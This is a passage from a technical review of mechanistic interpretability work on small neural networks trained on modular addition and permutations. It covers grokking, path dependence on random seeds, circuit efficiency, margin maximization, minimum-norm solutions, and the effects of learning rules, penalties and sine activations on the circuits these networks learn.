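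Both groups' results suggest that the choice happens early. In Ding and colleagues' networks, the learning signal that reached the embedding peaked around step 100 and was close to zero after step 1,000, although training continued to step 30,000. A network that He and colleagues trained on 75% of the table with weight decay had only memorized its training cells by step 2,200, yet most of its neurons already showed a leading frequency under some noise. Later training mostly removed the noise. The threshold that Wang and colleagues describe would help make the choice permanent, since a frequency that has fallen below it keeps shrinking.

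### Tasks in which the options are unequal

For addition with a prime p, all frequencies start with equal chances. Chughtai and colleagues studied what happens when the options differ, using networks that compose permutations of five objects. These networks learn representations instead of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation, and a network can usefully learn six of them. The simplest, the sign representation, assigns +1 or −1 to a permutation depending on whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. It is easy to learn but only narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 possibilities. The others use matrices with four to six rows, and any one of them is enough to identify the answer.

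Across 50 seeds, the networks most often learned the sign representation and the standard representation, whose matrices have four rows. They learned three others less often and never learned the one with six rows. Networks most commonly learned two representations, but some learned more. In the run that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in detail, the sign representation appeared around epoch 250 and the standard one only around epoch 50,000. Simpler representations generally, but not always, appeared first.

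The task makes some representations more likely than others in these networks, and the seed determines which of them a particular run learns. Simplicity doesn't fully explain the preference. A close relative of the standard representation has the same size and performs better for a given total weight, yet the networks learned it less often. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that it might be possible to predict from the starting weights which representations a network will learn. Ding and colleagues later did something close to this for modular addition, but no one has yet run a comparable test on the permutation networks.

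Chughtai and colleagues also trained perceptrons and transformers on seven tasks of this type, including addition mod 113, with four seeds each. They found the same general algorithm in all of them, although other researchers describe such networks in terms of cosets. For modular addition, their measurements can't rule out a mixture of clocks and pizzas, because the team looked for waves in a + b after the ReLU, which both algorithms produce.

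### Whether the seed can change the algorithm

These results amount to path dependence in the choice of frequencies. Networks with the same architecture and the same final training learn different frequencies because they started differently, and further training doesn't remove the difference. Some of the experiments also varied the training cells, but Ding and colleagues' changes to the embedding show that the starting weights have their own effect.

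None of these studies shows that the seed alone changes the algorithm. Sager and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by keeping the training cells fixed, so that their networks differed only in their starting weights, and all of the networks had the clock-like scores described earlier. The wide spread of scores among transformers with ordinary attention comes closest to a counterexample, but some of that spread could arise because the networks learned different frequencies by chance, without any change of algorithm.

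The equations of Wang and colleagues suggest that the seed could matter more when a network has only a few neurons per frequency. Their network has separate weights for the two inputs, so each neuron has two input phases. Training aligns the output phase with the sum of the two but leaves their difference close to its random starting value. In a wide network these differences average out and the logits look like a clock's. With only a few neurons per frequency, most of them might happen to get similar differences, and the logits would then have the weak pairs of a pizza. This follows from the equations and the analysis of phases in the previous section, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it in the paper.

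*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports that the seed can determine whether a network groks at all, but this result doesn't identify which algorithm the successful runs learned. On tasks with inputs of unlimited length, the seed can also affect how well a trained network handles inputs longer than those in training, as *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports for transformers trained with ten seeds per task. The paper translates trained networks into short programs, and sometimes obtains the same program from two networks with different circuits. Inputs to modular addition have a fixed length, so networks trained on it can't be compared on longer inputs to reveal such a difference.

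## Theory of the end point: which solutions weight decay prefers

The starting weights influence which frequencies lead early in training, but that lead may not last, because weight decay keeps changing a network long after it has fitted its training cells. If weight decay always brought the network to a single solution with the lowest weight norm, the starting weights and the rest of the training history would affect only how long that took. Three lines of theory describe the solutions that weight decay favours. One compares whole circuits, another derives the best network exactly, and the third studies all the networks with the lowest weight norm together.

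### Circuit efficiency

*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) proposes that grokking occurs when a network first learns patterns that generalize poorly and only later learns patterns that generalize well. The second kind are slower to learn, but training ultimately favours them. The paper's model assumes this eventual preference.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes weight decay's preference to circuit efficiency. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with little weight. Once a network gets every training cell right, larger logits still lower its loss, but weight decay penalises the larger weights they need. Training therefore tends to strengthen the circuit that produces the largest logits for its weight and to weaken the others.

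To check that this can produce grokking, Varma and colleagues simulated two fixed lookup tables, one that memorized and one that generalized, and trained only their strengths. Grokking appeared when the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to learn. When the generalizing table was less efficient, held-out loss never fell, and when both tables learned equally fast, it fell without delay.

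They then measured efficiency in one-layer transformers trained on addition mod 113. They produced networks that could only memorize by giving the training cells random answers. To get networks that relied on the general mechanism, they trained on large parts of the table and checked that waves in a + b − c made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. Only the memorizing networks needed more weight to reach a given logit as the number of training cells grew, as the usual explanation of grokking assumes.

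There should therefore be a critical training-set size below which memorizing requires a smaller weight norm than generalizing. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its solution if training continued on fewer cells than this. They trained networks on the full table, continued training on a small part of it, and found the predicted effect, which they call ungrokking. On small enough subsets, held-out accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The size at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. This also fits the theory, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both kinds of circuit without changing which one requires the smaller norm.

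Ungrokking is good evidence that a network's training history has little effect on whether it ends up memorizing or generalizing. These networks had already learned a perfect solution, but further training removed it once they could fit the training cells with a smaller weight norm.

The choice between two generalizing circuits may work differently. Networks trained from different seeds needed considerably different amounts of weight to produce the same logit. Varma and colleagues speculate that circuits for the same algorithm differ in efficiency, for example because they use different frequencies, and that the starting weights determine which circuit training finds. If they are right, weight decay can remove memorization and still leave the network with a less efficient set of frequencies.

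### When a better circuit takes over

A made-up example with two circuits shows how an inferior circuit could survive. Suppose that each circuit adds

e · P^κ

to the correct logit, where P is the sum of its squared weights, e is its efficiency and κ sets how quickly its contribution grows with P. The old circuit has e = 1 and the new one has e = 2. The network needs a total logit of 8, and weight decay favours the division of labour with the smallest total P. At first, the old circuit does all the work.

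| Division of labour | Total P for κ = 1 | Total P for κ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old circuit alone | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 of squared weight in the new circuit, old circuit supplies the rest | 7.9 | 4.08 |
| New circuit alone | 4 | 2.52 |

With κ = 1, putting 0.1 into the new circuit adds 0.2 to the logit. The old circuit then needs to supply only 7.8, so the total falls to 7.9. Every further transfer saves weight at the same rate, so the new circuit takes over completely.

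With κ = 1.5, the old circuit alone needs P = 4, because 4^1.5 = 8. Putting 0.1 into the new circuit adds only 2 × 0.1^1.5, or about 0.06, to the logit. The old circuit still needs about 3.98, so the total rises to 4.08. The complete new circuit would need a much smaller P than the old one, but the total first rises to about 4.31, when the new circuit supplies a fifth of the logit, and falls only after that.

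A training process that lowers the total in small steps could therefore keep the old circuit. If the new circuit had started out supplying more than a fifth of the logit, the same process would have led it to take over. The final solution would then depend on the network's history, even though weight decay acts throughout and the new circuit alone would give a lower total in both cases. The next section describes experiments that switch the learning rule after grokking to test whether established circuits persist in real networks.

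κ is half the number of weight layers multiplied together between input and logit. Suppose there are L such layers, with ReLU between them and no biases. Doubling every weight multiplies the logit by 2^L, because each layer contributes a factor of 2, and multiplies the sum of squared weights, P, by 4. The logit therefore scales as P^(L/2). A perceptron with one layer of neurons and no trainable embedding has two weight layers, so κ = 1. A trainable embedding adds a third layer and raises κ to 1.5.

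Varma and colleagues use an equivalent model with different notation. Their κ is the number of layers, twice the value here, and they measure a circuit's weight by the square root of P. They prove a result for circuits that all give the same logits on the training cells. In the example's notation, the combination with the lowest weight-decay penalty uses only the most efficient circuit when κ is 1 or more, and a mixture when κ is below 1. At κ = 0.5, that combination gets 6.4 of the logit from the new circuit and 1.6 from the old one. Their simulation of the lookup tables used the equivalent of κ = 0.6, where a mixture also has the lowest penalty.

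The theorem describes the combination with the smallest weight penalty, but not how training would reach it. At κ = 1.5 that combination is the new circuit alone, as the theorem requires, but small steps from the old circuit don't lead there. Varma and colleagues describe a "rich get richer" effect when κ is above 1, because adding to the largest circuit increases the penalty least. The same effect would help an inferior circuit that was already large.

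Real circuits differ from this example in ways that could make history matter less. The example gives each circuit its own weights, but a clock circuit and a pizza circuit can use the same circles in the embedding. A new circuit that reuses the old one's embedding has to grow only two layers, its hidden and output weights, so κ is effectively 1 and the barrier disappears. Circuits that work at different frequencies also aren't interchangeable. A second frequency can be worth adding even if it is less efficient, because it lowers the logits of wrong answers that the first leaves high.

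The right value of κ for a transformer is also unclear, because attention multiplies some signals and skip connections let others bypass layers. Counting layers gives a value above 1, which would rule out mixtures in the solution weight decay prefers. However, Varma and colleagues found networks that ended with intermediate held-out accuracy, which they call semi-grokking and attribute to a mixture of memorizing and generalizing circuits. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 cells, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size, and at least six clearly ended this way. They guess that many of these would have generalized fully with more training.

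### Margin maximization

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives which networks for modular addition have the largest margin, without following their training. A network's margin is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, on the pair of inputs where this difference is smallest. Any accurate network can increase its margin by scaling up its weights, so the paper fixes the total weight and looks for the largest margin. This is equivalent to fixing the margin and looking for the smallest total weight. A theorem by Wei and colleagues links the margin to weight decay. As the penalty on weights approaches zero, the networks with the lowest possible penalised loss approach the largest margin possible for their total weight.

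The network in their proof has one layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, no trainable embedding, and the complete table as its training set. They prove that every network with the largest margin has three properties:

- Each neuron works at a single frequency.
- Each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases.
- At least one neuron works at each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

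The first two properties match what He and colleagues derived from the growth equations, in which frequencies compete from the start of training. Morwani and colleagues derive them from the end point alone.

A neuron contributes most to the margin, on average, when it uses a single frequency. This is because its average contribution contains, for each frequency, the product of the wave sizes in the weights on a, the weights on b and the output weights. If a neuron divides its squared weight equally between two frequencies, each wave shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of about 2.83, so the two products together are 71% of what a single frequency would give.

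The network as a whole has a larger margin when it uses all frequencies, because the margin is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one. With p = 7, suppose the clock waves give the correct answer a total logit of 3. The margin is 1.13 if one frequency supplies all of it and 2.40 if two supply equal shares. If all three supply equal shares, every wrong answer scores −0.5 and the margin is 3.5. Leaving out any frequency makes some wrong answers score higher than others, which reduces the margin.

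This result leaves very little for training history to affect. The best network has the same margin on every pair and gives all wrong answers the same logit, so all the best networks have the same outputs, apart from a constant added to all the logits for a given pair. Their circuits can differ in which neurons carry which frequency and in the neurons' phases. The networks' outputs follow the clock formula, although each neuron only squares a sum.

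However, the result depends on an unusual penalty. A squaring neuron's contribution is quadratic in its input weights and linear in its output weights, so it grows like P^1.5, and ordinary weight decay would favour a few large neurons. Morwani and colleagues instead penalise the cube of each neuron's norm, which is P^1.5. Each neuron's penalty is then proportional to its contribution, as with κ = 1, so spreading the computation over many neurons and frequencies doesn't increase the total penalty.

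A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five of the 56 frequencies for p = 113. Suppose each frequency has its own weights, all frequencies are equally strong and the logits follow the clock formula. If κ = 1, using all 56 frequencies gives about twice the margin of those five for the same total squared weight. If κ = 1.5, the five give a margin about 60% larger than the 56 do. The extra frequencies separate the answers better, but at κ = 1.5 this gain is smaller than the loss from dividing the weight among so many.

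This may explain the earlier finding that perceptrons without a trainable embedding use all the frequencies, while those with an embedding or another layer use only a handful. The calculation compares only two solutions and doesn't show that five is the best number of frequencies. But it suggests that weight decay can favour using a few frequencies, so their small number need not be only a leftover from early training. Something else would still determine which frequencies the network uses.

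Experiments by Morwani and colleagues agree well with their theorem where it applies. With squaring neurons and the special penalty, networks trained on addition mod 71 reached the predicted margin, and nearly every neuron had a single frequency. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, a typical neuron had about 90% of its power at one frequency, so the theorem's description is only approximate for the networks researchers usually train.

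The mismatch is larger for networks that compose permutations of five objects. Morwani and colleagues prove that the best squaring network uses all six useful representations, and networks trained under their penalty approached the predicted margin. Chughtai and colleagues used different neurons and ordinary weight decay, and their networks most often learned only two. The activation function also matters. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies sums of many numbers and constructs sine networks with large margins relative to the size of their weights. In the best ReLU networks known to Huang and Li, this relative margin shrinks exponentially as the number of terms grows. Therefore, no single way of doing modular addition minimizes every weight penalty in every architecture.

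### The whole set of minimum-norm solutions

Several networks may tie for the smallest sum of squared weights, so *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies every network that reaches this minimum while keeping the correct logit at least 1 above every other on each training cell. These minimum-norm solutions all fit the training cells but may give different answers elsewhere.

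Gu and colleagues choose a threshold for held-out accuracy and sort tasks into three types:

| Type | Minimum-norm solutions that reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| All-good | all |
| Mixed | some, but not all |
| No-good | none |

The type can depend on which cells are in the training set, so they calculate the probability of each type when those cells are chosen at random. Their tasks are Latin squares, tables in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. The addition table is one example. The network has a separate embedding for each input, one layer of ReLU neurons and an output layer.

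Their main theorem concerns abelian groups, which are operations, such as modular addition, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter and every operation can be undone. If the table grows while a fixed fraction of it is available for training, the lowest held-out accuracy among the minimum-norm solutions approaches 100%, with probability approaching 1 over the random choice of training cells. Large abelian tasks are therefore almost always all-good, for any accuracy threshold below 100%.

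The proof for addition first constructs a network that computes the whole table with a small weight norm, using a number of frequencies proportional to log p. This network also fits the training cells, so no minimum-norm solution can have a larger norm. The proof then shows that networks with norms this small can produce only a limited variety of error patterns. If such a network fits the training cells but is wrong on a fixed share of the table, all its errors must be on held-out cells. For any one error pattern, the probability of this decreases exponentially with the number of cells in the table. The decrease is fast enough that, even summed over all the patterns, the probability that any such network exists approaches zero.

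By contrast, Gu and colleagues prove that for Latin squares drawn uniformly at random, so many squares agree with the training cells that no method can reliably fill in a fixed share of the remaining cells as the table grows.

An all-good task guarantees accuracy but not a shared algorithm. A task would still be all-good if half its minimum-norm solutions were clocks and the other half pizzas. The proof uses the number of errors and the total weight, and doesn't require the solutions to resemble the low-weight network in its first step.

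Because of a symmetry, several sets of frequencies can have the same minimum weight norm. In a minimum-norm network trained on the complete addition table for p = 113, renaming the numbers as described in the first section generally changes the frequencies. The norm stays the same, because renaming only rearranges the rows of the embedding and output weights. If the minimum-norm network uses only a few frequencies, up to 56 different sets of frequencies tie. A random training set breaks the tie, because the renamed network would have to fit different cells of the table. The remaining difference in norm may be too small to overcome the advantage some frequencies get from the initial weights.

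Gu and colleagues also tested renaming in experiments with p = 97, where they randomly rearranged the rows, columns and symbols of the addition table. A simple formula no longer describes the result. The original table is a polynomial mod 97 with two terms, while the rearranged tables need more than 9,100. They still have the structure of addition, and rearranging the weights of a minimum-norm solution for the original table in the same way gives a minimum-norm solution for the rearranged one.

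Thirty networks, three seeds for each of ten rearranged tables, were trained on 30% of the cells. All of them memorized first and then generalized, with final held-out accuracies between 96.9% and 100%. As a control, 24 networks were trained on eight Latin squares assembled from random matchings, whose polynomials had about as many terms as those of the rearranged tables. These networks also fitted their training cells, but none exceeded 0.14% accuracy on the held-out cells, below the 1% expected from guessing.

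In these runs, the seed strongly affected when the networks generalized but hardly affected whether they eventually got the answers right. Gu and colleagues attribute about 93% of the variation in timing across the 30 networks to the seed and 7% to the particular rearrangement. They measured accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the seed affected which algorithm or frequencies the networks learned.

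A mixed task would allow a different kind of dependence on training history, in which two networks that weight decay favors equally give different answers to held-out inputs. Gu and colleagues know of no family of Latin squares in which the share of mixed cases doesn't shrink to zero as the tables grow, and they leave open whether one exists.

### How close finite training gets

The theories describe ideal end points that trained networks may not reach. The theorem by Wei and colleagues applies to the lowest possible loss as the weight penalty approaches zero. Experiments use a fixed penalty, sometimes a strong one, and the low loss that training finds may not be the lowest. The theorem by Gu and colleagues requires p² hidden neurons (9,409 for p = 97), but they trained networks with 512 and stopped after 80,000 updates. They note that the accuracy of such runs doesn't prove the networks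 are minimum-norm solutions.

Even when the theory guarantees success for large tables, smaller ones can give mixed results. Gu and colleagues trained six networks on each of two abelian groups with 64 elements, using about 30% of the table. All six learned XOR on six-digit binary numbers perfectly. On addition mod 64, only three of six exceeded 99% held-out accuracy, and the median was 94.9%.

Varma and colleagues found more direct evidence that training from random weights can miss the best available solution. They trained networks on reduced training sets, starting either from random weights or from networks that had already grokked the full table. In every comparison, the networks that had already grokked ended with a lower training loss. Held-out accuracy also differed. One network started from random weights reached about 70% with roughly 2,000 training cells, while networks that had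 grokked first ended at about 70% with 800 to 1,000.

This is close to the sharper test of path dependence, since the architecture and final task are the same and only the earlier training differs. However, the effect concerns the balance between memorizing and generalizing, and doesn't show whether the networks used different generalizing algorithms. It might also shrink with longer training. One network with 1,532 training cells stayed at about 55% held-out accuracy for ten million epochs, then its total weight dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues speculate that training had found a more efficient circuit. Anyone who had stopped the run a few million epochs earlier could have mistaken the plateau for its end point.

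## Adding a preference: learning rules, penalties and activation functions

Most experiments on modular addition train with weight decay, which builds in a preference for small weights. Experimenters can add other preferences by changing the learning rule, which turns the network's errors into weight changes, by penalising something other than squared weights, or by replacing the ReLU. Such a preference might change the algorithm, the frequencies or only the number of neurons involved. It might also matter only if it is present while the solution forms. Experimenters can test this by changing the learning rule after grokking.

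### Equal learning signals

Sager and colleagues varied the learning rule, the combination of a method that computes each neuron's learning signal and an optimizer that turns those signals into weight changes. Their standard rule is backpropagation with Adam. Backpropagation computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and Adam rescales it separately for each weight. They trained perceptrons with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on addition mod 31, with the two inputs side by side, and held out 40% of the 961 input pairs.

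To measure how many neurons a circuit uses, they looked at the weights that lead out of each neuron in the first hidden layer. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the lengths of these outgoing weight vectors. For n neurons, the circuit participation is

(a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (n · (a₁² + … + aₙ²))

Multiplying it by n gives the effective number of neurons. With four neurons:

| Lengths of the outgoing weights | Participation | Effective neurons |
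|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16/16 = 1 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 36/48 = 0.75 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 |

Under the standard rule, participation was 0.60, which gives the 154 effective neurons mentioned in the first section. About 84 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average. This concentration developed during the grokking delay. When the networks first fitted their training cells, around epoch 100, participation was still 0.997. By the time held-out accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, participation had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67, and changed little after that.

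Sager and colleagues then introduced credit equalization. A neuron's credit is the size of the gradient for its incoming weights. At every step, they rescaled each neuron's gradient to the layer's average size and left its direction unchanged. If four neurons have credits of 8, 4, 3 and 1, the average is 4, so the rule halves the gradient of the neuron with 8 and quadruples that of the neuron with 1. Adam then uses the rescaled gradients as usual.

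With full equalization, participation rose to 0.99, or 254 effective neurons, and no neuron was nearly unused. The training loss, average margin and total weight stayed within a few percent of their standard values. Held-out accuracy fell by about two percentage points, but spreading the circuit doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, both rules reached 99.8% held-out accuracy, with 332 effective neurons under the standard rule and 2,046 with equalized credit.

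Outgoing weights could be misleading, because a neuron with large outgoing weights has little influence if it is rarely active. Sager and colleagues therefore also removed one neuron at a time and measured the change in the correct logit. Participation calculated from these changes rose from 0.42 to 0.80, so the computation did spread over more neurons, but less evenly than the weights indicated.

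### The signal relative to the decay

Equalization changes the balance between the gradient and weight decay in each neuron. In the standard set-up, the optimizer adds the decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales the total. Because of this rescaling, a neuron's weights move by about the same amount whether the total is large or small, so the effect of decay depends on its share of the total. If the decay term has size 1 in two neurons whose gradients have sizes 10 and 0.1, decay is a small part of the total in the first neuron and most of it in the second. Both neurons' weights move by about the same amount, but the second neuron's weights mainly shrink.

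Sager and colleagues tested this by rescaling the gradient and the decay separately:

| Change to each neuron | Gradient relative to decay | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| None | as in the standard rule | 0.61 |
| Equalize the gradient | rebalanced | 0.99 |
| Rescale only the decay, by the inverse factor | rebalanced | 0.99 |
| Equalize the gradient and rescale the decay by the same factor | as in the standard rule | 0.57 |

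The most informative result is in the last row, where all neurons received equal gradients but the circuit stayed concentrated because the balance between gradients and decay had not changed.

The same condition explains why the number of neurons sharing a rescaling factor matters. A shared factor rescales every neuron in a group alike, so it can't make up for one neuron receiving less credit than the others. When Sager and colleagues divided the layer into groups and gave each group one factor, groups of eight or more neurons left participation within about 0.02 of the standard value. Groups of four raised it to 0.70, pairs to 0.75 and single neurons to 0.99.

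They also replaced Adam with eight other optimizers. Seven of them, including RMSProp, Muon and Shampoo, gave participation between 0.47 and 0.61. Only Nero, which rescales the gradient of each neuron separately, spread the circuit, with participation of 0.99 and held-out accuracy of 98.5%. Lion gives every neuron an update of the same size, but it processes gradient and decay together, and its participation was only 0.54.

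The result for Nero is weaker evidence than the controlled rescaling, because Nero also ran without weight decay and fixes the length of each neuron's incoming weights. Fixing that length under the standard rule raised participation only to 0.66, so the fixed length can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of Nero's gradient rescaling from the effect of running without weight decay.

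The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient. With AdamW, the perceptrons already had a participation of 0.91, and equalization raised it only to 0.96. In a transformer modelled on that of Nanda and colleagues, participation in the layer of neurons was 0.955 under both rules. Networks that learn modular addition do not always form concentrated circuits.

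### Switching the rule after grokking

The final circuit could depend on the learning rule used while it formed, or only on the rule used at the end. To test this, Sager and colleagues trained networks for 20,000 epochs under one rule, well past grokking, and then for 30,000 epochs under the other. The task and data stayed the same, and control networks kept their original rule throughout.

| Rule before | Rule after | Participation before | Participation after |
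|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Standard | Equalized | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Equalized | Equalized | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Equalized | Standard | 0.99 | 0.72, still falling |

The established circuit changed quickly when equalization replaced the standard rule. In a separate run with more frequent measurements, participation passed 0.95 within 300 epochs, while held-out accuracy stayed above 98%. By this measure, a network's earlier training had almost no lasting effect. Continued training under the standard rule would not have spread the circuit this much, since standard networks trained for 200,000 epochs still had a participation of 0.605.

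Training before the switch may leave a small trace in what the neurons do. Participation, measured by removing neurons, rose from 0.40 to 0.72 after the switch and changed little between 10,000 and 30,000 epochs. Networks with equalized credit from the start reached 0.80 to 0.83. These figures come from separate experiments with five to eight seeds, so the gap is only suggestive evidence of a lasting effect.

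The reverse switch was much slower. In the main experiment, participation was 0.72 after 30,000 epochs under the standard rule. In the separate run it was 0.67, and in both it was still falling. A network that starts from random weights reaches a similar level in about 1,500 epochs. Starting from the spread-out circuit therefore slowed concentration by a factor of at least 20. The runs were too short to show whether participation would return to 0.60. If it did, the earlier rule would affect only how long concentration takes, but if it settled higher, networks with the same final training would remain different.

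A simplified model in the paper suggests a reason for the asymmetry. The model is a linear network in which each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight. Ordinary training multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which preserves their ratios, while equalized training adds the same amount to each, which brings their ratios closer to 1. Suppose two weights start at 1 and 3, and training brings the larger to 12. The smaller reaches 4 under ordinary training and 10 under equalized training. Equalized training therefore reduces existing inequalities, while ordinary training has little inequality to amplify in a circuit that is already even. The model leaves out weight decay and assumes small starting weights, so it explains the switch only loosely.

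Another control shows that concentration needs a lasting advantage for the same neurons. When Sager and colleagues kept the standard rule's unequal credit sizes but randomly reassigned them among neurons at every step, participation ended at 0.99. When they instead kept one random assignment for the whole run, participation followed the imposed inequality. A neuron can therefore drop out because it persistently receives a weak signal, even if its starting weights did not make it less useful.

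These switches don't show whether one algorithm could resist replacement by another. The earlier example with two circuits had a barrier because a small piece of the new circuit was inefficient by itself. Spreading a computation over more neurons may not have such a barrier, since the network can gradually strengthen unused neurons while the old ones still give the right answers.

### One algorithm under every rule

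Sager and colleagues report that every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same periodic algorithm, but that the preference for equal credit changed the circuit. This conclusion seems right, though some of their checks are stronger than others.

In one check, they fitted a sum of waves in a + b − c to the logits on the training cells, and the fitted formula gave the right answer on every held-out cell. This is weak evidence if the fit can use all 15 frequencies for p = 31, because such a fit just averages all logits with the same value of a + b − c. The correct logits have the highest average in any network that gets its training cells right, so a network that had only memorized would also pass. The waves explained 57% of the variance in the logits of standard networks and 42% in those with equalized credit. The unexplained part differed greatly between seeds, so there is little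 sign of a second algorithm common to all the networks.

Removing frequencies from the input weights is a better test. A standard network's accuracy fell to 19% when its six strongest frequencies were removed and to 62% when six random ones were. With equalized credit, the figures were 46% and 71%. Both kinds of network therefore relied on their strongest frequencies. Together with the absence of a pizza component reported earlier, this supports the claim that the algorithm stayed the same.

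Equalization did change the frequencies somewhat, spreading the computation over more of them as well as over more neurons. With only its six strongest frequencies left, a standard network still got 86% of the held-out cells right, while an equalized network got 69%. Individual neurons also became more specialized. The average share of a neuron's input strength at its main frequency, measured in squared weights, rose from 67% to 88%.

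The pizza algorithm was also unlikely to appear in this experiment, because perceptrons with side-by-side inputs tend to have clock-like scores anyway. A better test of whether a learning rule can determine which algorithm a network learns would use an architecture that can learn either, such as a wide transformer with ordinary attention.

Some learning rules prevented generalization. Feedback alignment, which replaces part of backpropagation with fixed random weights, fitted the training cells, but its accuracy on held-out cells stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. Sager and colleagues also built artificial rules that add a sideways push to the gradient. Networks grokked if the push changed direction at random at every step or faded as the loss fell. They memorized without generalizing if the push kept its direction and strength, probably because a steady push maintains weights that weight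 decay would otherwise remove. Among the rules that did lead to generalization, the choice of rule didn't affect which algorithm the network learned.

### Removing neurons

Circuits that give the same answers when intact can fail differently when they lose neurons. Sager and colleagues removed neurons from the first hidden layer without retraining:

| Order of removal | Limit | Standard rule | Equalized credit |
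|---|---|---|---|
| Most damaging neuron first | Neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first | Share removed with accuracy still at 90% or more | 62% | 20% |
| Least damaging neuron first | Neurons removed with accuracy still at 90% or more | 191 | 160 |

The spread-out circuit tolerates damage better because it depends less on any one neuron. It also did better under random deletion, averaging about 77% accuracy over deletions of up to 80% of the layer, compared with 67% for the concentrated circuit. The concentrated circuit is easier to compress, since many of its neurons contribute almost nothing. Those spare neurons also help it learn a related task, which the next section discusses.

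Sager and colleagues obtained the same tolerance to random deletion by forcing the outgoing weights to be nearly equal, without changing the gradients. Dropout had a similar effect. So in these networks, tolerance seems to result from how the weights are distributed, not from the method that produced that distribution.

Participation doesn't measure how many neurons a network needs. The standard network had about 154 effective neurons, but it still reached 95% accuracy after careful pruning to 70. An AdamW network with a participation of 0.93 could be pruned almost as far, to 77. So researchers who extract a minimal circuit may reach different conclusions about a network than those who count its effective neurons.

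### Penalties for size, sparsity and distance

Other penalties can express preferences that ordinary weight decay lacks. Take four weights, either concentrated in one place as 2, 0, 0, 0 or spread out as 1, 1, 1, 1:

| Penalty | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (weight decay) | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 2 | 4 |
| Largest absolute value (ℓ∞) | 2 | 1 |

Weight decay penalises the two arrangements equally, while L1 favours the concentrated one and ℓ∞ the spread-out one. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) uses an explicit ℓ∞ penalty to study grokking in networks with squaring neurons. L1 has been less successful in transformers. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues consistently found no grokking with it, and suggests that L1 may be too weak when the weights are large, because it shrinks large and small weights by the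 same amount. The network could then keep inflating its logits until rounding errors halt learning.

The same paper shows that perceptrons that grok without weight decay still concentrate on a few frequencies. A network therefore doesn't need weight decay to develop a periodic solution, though weight decay may help determine how many frequencies remain.

A penalty can also favour weight matrices of low rank, which respond in only a few independent directions. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) penalises the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds in each direction. When trained on 40% of the addition table, transformers with this penalty exceeded 95% held-out accuracy within 3,000 steps, while those with ordinary weight decay stayed below 50%. The effective rank of the matrices that set the attention weights fell from about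 35 to 3 within 500 steps, compared with about 25 under ordinary decay.

A difference in rank this large is a real change in the representation, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. The clock algorithm could work with low-rank attention, since each head in Nanda and colleagues' network followed a wave of a single frequency, and the pizza algorithm doesn't need learned attention at all.

Brain-inspired modular training adds a preference for short connections. The method, described in *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023), assigns each neuron a position in space and penalises every connection by its length times the absolute value of its weight. A connection of weight 0.5 has a penalty of 0.5 if its length is 1, and 1.5 if its length is 3. During training, the method also swaps neurons to shorten their connections. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit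 Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarises the method as L1, locality and swapping.

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. Ordinary weight decay penalises both arrangements equally, but a locality penalty distinguishes them. To that extent, the locality penalty affects which circuit the network learns but not which algorithm. It also favours sparse connections, however, which could favour one algorithm over another if the two needed different numbers of connections. Testing this would require training networks with and without the penalty and comparing their phases or their clock and pizza scores.

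### Activation functions that repeat

Replacing the ReLU with a sine makes a different sequence of steps possible. With w = 2πk/p as before, let one neuron add the ordinary numbers wa and wb and take the sine of the total. Let a second neuron do the same after adding a quarter turn. Their outputs are

sin(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b) + π/2) = cos(w(a + b))

The output weights cos wc and sin wc then combine them into the clock's logit, cos(w(a + b − c)). For p = 7, k = 1 and the sum 5 + 4, the total is 9/7 of a turn. The sine has the same value there as at 2/7 of a turn, so the sum wraps around without a separate step.

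Huang and Li prove that two sine neurons are enough for exact modular addition, however many numbers the network has to add. The solution above differs from both the clock and the pizza as described so far, because its input weights place the numbers on a line, not on a circle, and the network neither multiplies coordinates nor doubles an angle. The scores of Zhong and colleagues would also give it contradictory labels, since its logits respond identically to small shifts in a and b, as in a pizza, but its correct logit is the same for every pair, as in a clock.

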